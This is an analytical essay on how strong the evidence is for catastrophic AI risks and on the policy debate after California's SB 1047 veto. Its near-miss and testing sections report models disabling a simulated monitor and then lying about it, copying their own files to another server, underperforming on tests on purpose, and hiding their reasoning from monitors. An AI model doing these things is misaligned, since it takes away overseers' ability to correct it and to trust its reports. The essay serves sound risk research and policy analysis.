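There is a lot of evidence about the hazards of frontier AI, but it is uneven. Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed research published before December 2025, found solid evidence for some harms, including those from AI-generated images and video. For dangers that depend on future models, they had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

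Two of these dangers, a mass-casualty biological attack with an AI model's help and serious loss of control, have never happened. But criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, so only the largest kind would be unprecedented, such as one that cut off power or hospital care across a country. AI's effect is hard to measure even for ordinary attacks. Many kinds of attack have become more frequent, but Bengio and colleagues point out that some of the recorded increase may come from better detection.

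### Breaking a disaster into steps

Researchers judge whether a hazard is plausible by writing a threat model, which lists the steps an attacker or an AI system would have to take to cause the harm. They then check which of those steps current models can help with. A burglar, for example, has to choose a house, get in, find something valuable and leave unnoticed. A tool that opens any lock would make burglary easier, but the burglar could still fail at the other steps.

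A biological attack requires knowledge, materials, laboratory skill and a way to release the agent. AI models help most with knowledge. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. But a novice would still have to obtain equipment and controlled materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand, and experts disagree about how big an obstacle that is. They also disagree about whether AI is more useful to novices or to people with some training.

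Researchers have also used a specialised biological model to design the entire genome of a virus, which nobody had done with AI before. The virus infects bacteria, not people. The experiment showed that one step is possible in a harmless case, but nobody could responsibly test whether it is also possible with a dangerous human virus.

A cyberattacker has to choose a target, find a weakness in its software, break in, and then steal or destroy something. The evidence that AI helps is strongest for finding weaknesses and writing malicious code. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency, the teams' AI systems together found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In contests designed for people, one AI system placed in the top 3% at high-school level but solved nothing at professional level. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that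 an attacker had used its models for 80% to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions.

Bengio and colleagues say loss of control requires three conditions. An AI system must be capable of undermining human control, it must tend to use that capability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The tendency is the hardest to assess. With a biological attack or a cyberattack, analysts can assume that a person wants to do harm. Somebody might also deliberately tell an AI system to escape control, but the more common worry is that the system would do so because of goals its developers never intended.

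An experiment from the early 2020s showed that training can give an AI system the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, with the coin always in the same place. When they moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that location rather than to collect the coin, and during training the two looked the same. The experiment doesn't show that a system with the wrong goal would resist correction.

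The evidence on capability is changing quickly. In late 2025, AI agents still failed on long tasks, which Bengio and colleagues gave as one reason why current systems could not cause a serious loss of control. But the length of the tasks that agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By late 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so that reason is now much weaker.

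The third condition, opportunity, depends on what people allow an AI system to do. A system that can rent computers and move money has many more ways to escape control than a chatbot that only answers questions about train tickets.

### Test scores and laboratory trials

Capability evaluations test individual steps like these. Most consist of questions or computer tasks, which a company can repeat cheaply on each new model. The score provides some information about one step but does not measure risk. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of making a workable plan and a 5% chance of carrying it out, so the overall chance of success is 4%. A model that guaranteed a workable plan would raise the overall chance only to 5%, whereas one that raised the chance of carrying it out to 20% would raise the overall chance to 16%. These figures also leave out how many people would try and how many the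 police would stop.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, explains that companies could use biology tests to help rule out danger as long as models did worse than experts. Models now beat the experts on most of these tests, so the scores no longer rule out danger, but they don't establish it either.

Uplift trials give more direct evidence because they compare people with and without access to an AI model. Trials in 2024 found small effects or none, but they had few participants and used models that are now long out of date. In 2025, Anthropic found that its models, without their safeguards, helped people substantially more than the internet alone on stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

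In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices took biology tests on a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The published figure of "4.16 times more accurate" seems to be an odds ratio, since 17% is only about three and a half times 5%. On one test with long written answers, novices with and without AI did about equally well.

Answering questions is very different from working in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of practical work, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks on their own. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI models had their safety filters switched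 off, and the assessors did not know who had used them. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect of AI. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range, from 0.7 to 2.6, includes the possibility of no effect, and they chose this analysis only after the main comparison had shown no difference.

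Both groups of participants said YouTube had helped them most. As the weeks passed, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Some people with AI may not have used it well. METR notes that 40% never uploaded an image, although the models might have spotted mistakes in a photograph of their work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined one of the tasks. The original data suggested that 56 people in the AI group had planned it correctly but only 12 of them had succeeded. Lack of practical skill therefore seemed to be the main obstacle. From the participants' notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues worked out that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, which makes the success rate for that group 41% rather than 21%. Some of the others had followed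 bad advice from the AI models, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Nobody can tell how many of these people would have succeeded with a better plan, but a new trial might well find a larger effect.

Results like these go out of date quickly. AI companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and METR would like a new trial every six months. The trial also covered only novices. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder, partly because success is harder to define when experts are trying to do something new.

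### Near-misses in tests and in the world

Most near-misses for loss of control have happened in tests. In experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models switched off a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. Researchers told one model that certain files were its own, and it copied them to a new server.

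These experiments show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use, because the researchers set up situations that encouraged it. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) describes a similar limit to the findings of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Models could deliberately do badly on tests when prompted to, but the institute had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to do this or to copy itself.

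The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 are stronger evidence, because the models got into real organisations' computer systems. People had disabled some of the safeguards, so the incidents don't show what the models would have done with all of them in place. But people will sometimes disable safeguards, by mistake or on purpose, and a threat model has to allow for that.

A near-miss for a large cyberattack came in October 2026 and involved PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, October 2026, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites could install the fixes.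 The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, December 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). By 26 October attackers had broken into vulnerable servers that a researcher had set up as decoys, but there were no reports of mass attacks (SC Media UK, October 2026, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

Defenders with AI may have found the flaws first and fixed them before criminals did much damage. But criminals could have run similar audits, and would have told nobody what they found. The facts fit both accounts, and one incident cannot show how often defenders will find flaws first. Bengio and colleagues also left open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

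The PHP flaws are also weaker evidence about AI than they seem. People found serious flaws in widely used software long before AI could help, so the risk AI adds depends on how much faster or more often models find them. The incident still shows how much disruption a flaw can cause before anyone has exploited it widely.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found that some of the cryptography used to secure the internet is weaker than people had thought. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

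Nobody is known to have exploited the weaknesses, but governments and companies have already acted. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses first, and on 2 December it called for a faster switch to the newer standards. Both companies had planned to complete their own switch several years from now but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

The companies have not said which algorithms are weak or how the models found the problem, so outside cryptographers can't check the claim. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat. This confirmation is stronger evidence than the companies' own word, because the agency doesn't sell AI models.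 But the public still has to trust a judgement based on secret evidence, as it did with the bird flu papers in 2012.

In one respect the secrecy does less harm than it would have done in 2012. Health officials wanted the details of the bird flu experiments to look for the same changes in wild viruses, whereas a bank can replace its cryptography without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old kind. But secrecy did leave room for rumours. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets before the companies spoke.

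A mathematical weakness is unusually good evidence of a mechanism because experts who see the argument can check it, without having to guess whether a result in ferrets applies to people. They still have to judge how soon an attacker could use it. Since two companies found weaknesses separately, other groups with similar models may be able to do the same. The companies give this possibility as a reason to keep testing, because defenders gain time if they find a weakness first.

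It also helped that the remedy already existed. Organisations were going to adopt the newer standards anyway because of quantum computers, so the new evidence only had to justify adopting them sooner. A government that had to invent a replacement would have needed a stronger reason to start.

### What experts and forecasters expect

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so estimates of their probability come mostly from asking people. The largest study of this kind on biological attacks is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people who had done very well in forecasting tournaments. It asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how their answers would change if AI models reached various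 levels of ability.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on the same laboratory problem-solving test. Most participants expected a model to reach that level after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and its partner SecureBio found that o3 already had.

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk had already reached 1.5%. But they misjudged how soon a model would pass the test, so they may also have misjudged how passing it would affect the risk.

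The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies made their models harder to misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

The institute later had a rare chance to check such judgements against an experiment. Before the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict how many participants would complete the three main tasks:

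| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters, who had good records of predicting other events, made the most accurate predictions. The virologists were the least accurate even though they knew the most about the work, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. The groups were small, so chance could partly explain the difference between them.

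Across the two studies, experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, meaning one that people caused and that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. After learning the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. If a later trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, they would put the risk at 0.7%. They evidently thought laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles.

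These numbers cover more than AI-enabled attacks. Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, so the forecasters also had to judge how often laboratories leak, which Fouchier and his critics disagreed about.

For loss of control, the best-known estimates are older and cover much longer periods. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The first outcome includes the second, so the second can't be more likely. The wording of the questions, or who was asked each one, must have affected the results.

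Forecasters disagree with AI experts too. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants exchanged arguments for months, but few changed their minds. No experiment has yet tested these forecasts as the laboratory trial tested the biological ones.

### What the tests can miss

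A model that solves a problem in a test has shown that it can, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or software tools. Such tests therefore tend to show the minimum a model can do. Bengio and colleagues mention reports that outside researchers got some models to show more cyberattack skill than tests before release had found.

Scores can also be too high. A model may have seen the answers during training, or it may pick the right option in a multiple-choice question without understanding it. Even a genuine skill at finding flaws in a program when the model can read its source code may not transfer to a real target whose code is secret.

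Claims about what AI can't do become outdated especially quickly. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption. Ten months later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced the cryptographic weaknesses.

Some AI models can detect when they are being tested, a problem that scientists who study asteroids and viruses do not have. During evaluations, o3 produced written reasoning about whether the task was a test and whether to do badly on purpose. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. Dangerous behaviour in a test therefore shows that a model is capable of it, but good behaviour is weaker evidence, because the model may be safe or may have detected the test.

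Researchers discovered some of this by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but they may not be able to rely on that reasoning for much longer. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could get worse. In December, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

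Outsiders also depend on AI companies for much of the evidence. The companies have more capable models than the public can use, know what data went into them, and decide which test results to publish. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent scientists can't build their own to check the companies' results. Laws and treaties also limit which experiments researchers can do. Some secrecy is justified, since a full account of a biological test could help an attacker, but outsiders can't tell whether a company has withheld a result because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing.

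Government testing provides some independent evidence. The AI Security Institute, which has no model of its own to sell, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, including their abilities in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. But governments learned of the cryptographic weaknesses only because two companies looked for them in unreleased models and reported what they found.

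## Should regulators wait until AI risks are observed or can be reliably estimated?

On 29 September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes that had never happened. It would have required companies to take precautions and to test their most advanced models for the ability to cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener.

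Many opponents of SB 1047 objected that the danger lacked evidence. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), an industry coalition called the harms "entirely theoretical", because nobody had used an AI model to cause mass casualties. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that there was little scientific evidence of such harm but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which she said the bill largely ignored.

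Lofgren also thought the science of testing was too immature. Developers would have been liable under standards nobody had written yet. This objection is to the remedy and would matter even if a catastrophe were likely.

Supporters of the bill included two of the best-known AI researchers. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that it didn't require developers to get a licence.

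In the veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but insisted that its approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones, and that the bill would burden large models even when people used them for basic tasks.

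The danger from small models was as hypothetical as the danger from large ones, so Newsom was partly faulting the bill for covering too few unobserved hazards. Wiener complained that Newsom had criticized the bill for going both too far and not far enough, and called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

Newsom's veto message called for a "trajectory analysis", a study of where AI capabilities were heading, rather than proof of past harm. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others would help produce one.

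### A high standard for costly laws

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They reasoned that a major law could do more harm than good if lawmakers did not understand the danger. They did not define "highly committal" or say how much evidence would be enough.

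They still wanted governments to prepare, and recommended research on the marginal risk of AI, more openness from developers, perhaps a register of capable models, and an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a model gaining a specific capability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a development will happen could still agree on what to do if it does. The space agencies did something similar in 2017, when they agreed on the impact probability at which they would start planning a mission.

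The venture capitalist Martin Casado took the stricter position that governments should keep to existing regulation until people understood the marginal risks of AI. But nobody can measure the marginal risk of a model before it exists, and once it does, millions of people may be using it within weeks.

Many of the same researchers published an article in *Science* in July 2025 that put more emphasis on how laws can produce evidence. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* introduces the article. The researchers wanted lawmakers to encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, and track harms after release. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who can break a company's terms of service by checking whether its safeguards work.

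They also recommend better software security and tighter controls on biological materials, which would reduce the danger from attackers whether or not they use AI. This partly avoids the problem of missing evidence, because a government can justify such measures even if AI turns out to add very little risk.

### Probabilities without a past record

Surveys and forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities for an AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't use these estimates as a basis for regulating before harm occurs. The two computer scientists examine three ways of justifying a probability to a sceptic.

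One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

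Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate its probability from a tested theory. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. That assumption is shaky, and even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the AI.

The remaining way to estimate the risk is personal judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that these two groups' estimates differed by at least a factor of 100. The participants explained their answers at length, but mostly with speculation that anyone might offer.

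A forecaster's track record, which governments often rely on, can't show whether a 1% estimate should have been one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment about two forecasters. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under another, for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

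This is a strong argument against treating the published probabilities as measurements. It is weaker against forecasts of the steps towards a catastrophe, because researchers can check some of those forecasts, as they did with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts and object only to using forecasts of extinction in policy, especially to justify restrictions on AI development.

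They argue, partly on political grounds, that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their risk estimates. They focus on reasons forecasts might be too high. For example, people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can also confidently claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. The objection is fair. They can consistently put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, but that is a judgement about freedom and provides no evidence that the risk is small. Their claim that restrictions would probably increase the danger needs its own evidence.

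### The comparison with asteroids

Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroids as the one extinction risk that scientists can estimate well. They argue that scientists can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

The evidence on how often impacts occur is better than they suggest, because Chapman and Morrison also had lunar craters and asteroid counts to work from.

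The evidence on the consequences is worse. Chapman and Morrison assumed a death toll. The number of people who starve after a harvest fails depends on food stocks, trade and governments, which are not part of a "purely physical system". Their risk estimate therefore included a guess about society, as every estimate of AI risk does.

The risk of an asteroid impact is still much easier to estimate than the risk from AI. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that astronomers can collect data that settle the frequency of impacts even though no catastrophe occurs, so people who start with different opinions end up with nearly the same number. AI offers little evidence of this kind. A year without an AI catastrophe does little to settle the disagreement, because sceptics and people who expect disaster only from much more capable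 models would both have predicted it.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also pointed out that scientists can estimate how often asteroids would hit the Earth if people did nothing. AI has no such baseline, because people create the hazard and companies already make their models more controllable to sell them. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe may therefore be assuming a lot of safety work or hardly any.

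The asteroid case supports the claim that AI risk is much harder to estimate than asteroid risk, but it doesn't support waiting for a reliable estimate before acting, because the decision to search for asteroids never depended on precise odds. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, since they recommend policies that are useful even if the risk is negligible.

### Their position in 2026

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without resembling a separate, superintelligent species.

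By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had joined Rishi Bommasani, the lead author of the 2024 call for a high evidentiary standard, to start a research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They want regular tests for such automation to give society an early warning. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers written by AI agents.

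They still think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will limit how quickly its effects are felt. They want resilience to become central to managing the risks, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

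### Why the evidence may be missing

Opponents of waiting point out that a danger can be real even when there is no evidence of it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that what researchers know about AI is a biased sample of what there is to know.

Companies choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. A researcher can quickly count a model's openly insulting statements about a group of people, while subtler prejudice in its choice of words takes much more work to find.

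Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions made engineers too confident before it was destroyed on its tenth. A government that counts only observed harms will likewise overlook a hazard that has never occurred until the first disaster.

There is also concern about who does the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023, and many academics have taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

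Some of these biases can exaggerate danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think people who study AI risk are unusually inclined to believe in it, which would raise their estimates. Companies may also benefit from making their models sound powerful. The evidence could therefore overstate some risks and understate others, so correcting all of it in the same direction would be a mistake.

### Tobacco and fossil fuels

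Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence of AI risks to earlier ones about smoking and global warming. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". They print these remarks beside a passage from a 2024 letter about SB 1047 by Lofgren and other members of Congress, and ask readers to guess which is which.

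The resemblance to the tobacco industry's arguments is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that the critics of SB 1047 were wrong. Smoking is also a poor precedent for a hazard that has never occurred. By 1965, when tobacco companies were casting doubt on the harm from smoking, doctors could already count deaths from lung cancer.

Global warming and the hole in the ozone layer are closer precedents for hazards that have not yet occurred. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted the damage before they detected it, and how the predictions led people to look for it. However, in all these cases the people who wanted to wait turned out to be wrong. Waiting would have been right in the case of the 1976 swine flu campaign, although Hansen and Tickner found few others like it.

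Casper and colleagues directed their most pointed accusation at the 2024 article by Bommasani and others, which did not mention that five of its 17 authors had company ties. The five included a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of World Labs, Together AI, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl, all of which future AI laws might affect. Casper and colleagues thought a policymaker who knew about these ties might read the article very differently.

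In October 2024, the article gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the views were personal. The note didn't name the companies, so Casper and colleagues still considered the conflicts undisclosed. The 2025 follow-up in *Science* listed company ties by author, and it cited Casper and colleagues' paper when warning that people can misuse calls for evidence.

The criticism of the original article was justified, because readers need to know about company ties. But it doesn't refute the argument for a high standard of evidence, which people without such ties also make. The article also recommended more openness from AI companies, although a company that feared restrictions might well accept disclosure as the less burdensome option.

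### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. They agree with those who favor waiting that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that the less people know, the more they need process rules that make companies reveal information.

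They list 15 such measures. Developers would have to register their most capable models, assess the risks and let outsiders check, describe their security and shutdown procedures, and report serious incidents. The law would also protect employees who report violations. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the measures and the United States only one, a government institute for AI. American states have since passed disclosure laws.

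Without rules that require them to document risks, companies have a reason not to write their worries down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that if an engineer describes a possible fault in an email, an opposing lawyer may use it in court. If every company must document its risks, a careful one no longer takes on a legal risk that its competitors avoid.

They also defend the thresholds that Newsom disliked. They acknowledge that the cost of training a model is a crude guide to its danger. But if the law only requires registration, including a harmless model just creates some unnecessary paperwork. Newsom's objection is much more serious when the law restricts what the model's owner may do.

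Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible. That seems right for registration, but not for every rule about how developers work. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and Lofgren argued that no entrepreneur would build a business on a model that might vanish at any time. Under the list of 15 measures, developers would only have to document whether they have a shutdown procedure, which avoids this problem. Disclosure also has limits, because a company can't report a danger nobody knows how to test for.

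Some companies fear that disclosure will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that if it does, it will be because lawmakers found the information persuasive, which is how evidence is supposed to work.

### What California's experts counted as evidence

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the study that followed Newsom's veto, appeared in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill, but they rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. They accepted computer simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and comparisons with past cases, because the science of AI was too young for anything like the controlled trials medicine relies on.

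Their comparisons included tobacco and energy companies, some of which had hidden known dangers from the public. They said they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives, and that many of these companies had asked for transparency. They also described rules that worked well, such as those on seat belts, building codes and pesticides.

Lawmakers face what the 2025 International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma", a term Bommasani and colleagues have adopted. If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. But if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk.

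The evidence changed quickly in the months after the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that one of its models had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

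These findings were the companies' own and came from tests of separate steps. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues that summer found no clear benefit to novices. A lawmaker in June 2025 therefore had better evidence than Newsom had the previous September, but that evidence still did not show how likely an attack was.

Disclosure eases the dilemma because it imposes little burden and produces evidence in the meantime, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma. The astronomers who tracked asteroid 2024 YR4 knew roughly when they would find out whether it would hit Earth, whereas nobody knows when, or whether, tests will show how dangerous AI is. The next important advance may also happen inside a company before the company has anything to report.

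### Where the disagreement lies

Most of the researchers in this debate would have governments do something now:

| | What to do now | Costly restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues, 2024 article | Study marginal risk, increase transparency and build an early-warning system | Only on a high standard of evidence |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024 | Adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible | Reject restrictions on AI development |
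| Casper and colleagues, 2025 | Adopt 15 rules that produce evidence | Thin evidence may justify waiting, but need not |
| Bommasani and colleagues, California report | Require disclosure and incident reports, and protect whistleblowers | No position on any bill |

Casado's position is an exception, since new disclosure rules would also depart from existing regulation. Lofgren was in between. She supported SB 1047's whistleblower protections but considered most of its requirements premature.

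The main disagreement is over whether to impose burdensome restrictions when the evidence stays weak. A high standard of evidence works well if strong evidence arrives in time. If it never arrives, the standard rules out restrictions permanently, even if the danger is real. Under a low standard, a vivid story about a disaster could be enough to stop useful research. People on both sides may agree on every test result and differ only over which mistake would be worse.

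People also disagree about the costs of regulation, for which the evidence is often thin too. Lofgren warned that SB 1047 would make developers stop sharing their models freely and might drive companies out of California. Nobody had observed these effects, since the bill wasn't law, but she had a partial precedent in Meta's recent decision to withhold some advanced models from Europe because of its rules. If regulators accept a forecast like this as evidence of the costs of regulation, it is hard for them to dismiss equally well-supported forecasts of the dangers of AI.

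### Whether a warning would be enough

A government that waits for stronger evidence also has to act when the evidence arrives. Some writers have used pathogen research to predict whether governments would do so.

Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, compared AI to dangerous virus research in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Borelli called these intrusions AI's own "lab leaks". He wanted the federal government to make companies report such incidents, but he opposed anything as extreme as the ban on funding the virus research.

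The intrusions resemble the laboratory accidents of 2014, in which safeguards failed without causing a disaster. The case for mandatory reporting is stronger for AI in one respect, because the 2014 accidents happened in government laboratories, while officials may never hear about an AI incident if a private company doesn't disclose it.

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was much more pessimistic about warnings. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), he described pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. COVID-19 had killed millions of people, and only a small number of scientists wanted to do gain-of-function research, which had no large industry behind it. If governments could not agree to ban that research after such a pandemic, Soares saw little hope that they would restrain AI, which makes companies a great deal of money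 and poses dangers that are harder to explain.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that COVID-19 was only one case, and that governments sometimes fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. Other readers pointed to successes, including the asteroid search, the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and the American programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. One of Soares's defenders answered that controlling advanced AI would be harder than any of these. Another reader recalled research suggesting that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. That may help explain the success of the asteroid search, which took nothing away from anyone, but people do want AI.

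The AI researchers Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger questioned whether governments were the right audience for a warning. They hoped it would persuade AI companies to take more care, which could happen without any new law. This is plausible for a company that already worries about the danger, but a warning would do less to restrain a competitor that doesn't.

COVID-19 was also an ambiguous warning about gain-of-function research, because its origin is disputed. The accidents of 2014 were much smaller but a clearer warning, and they led to a funding pause within months.

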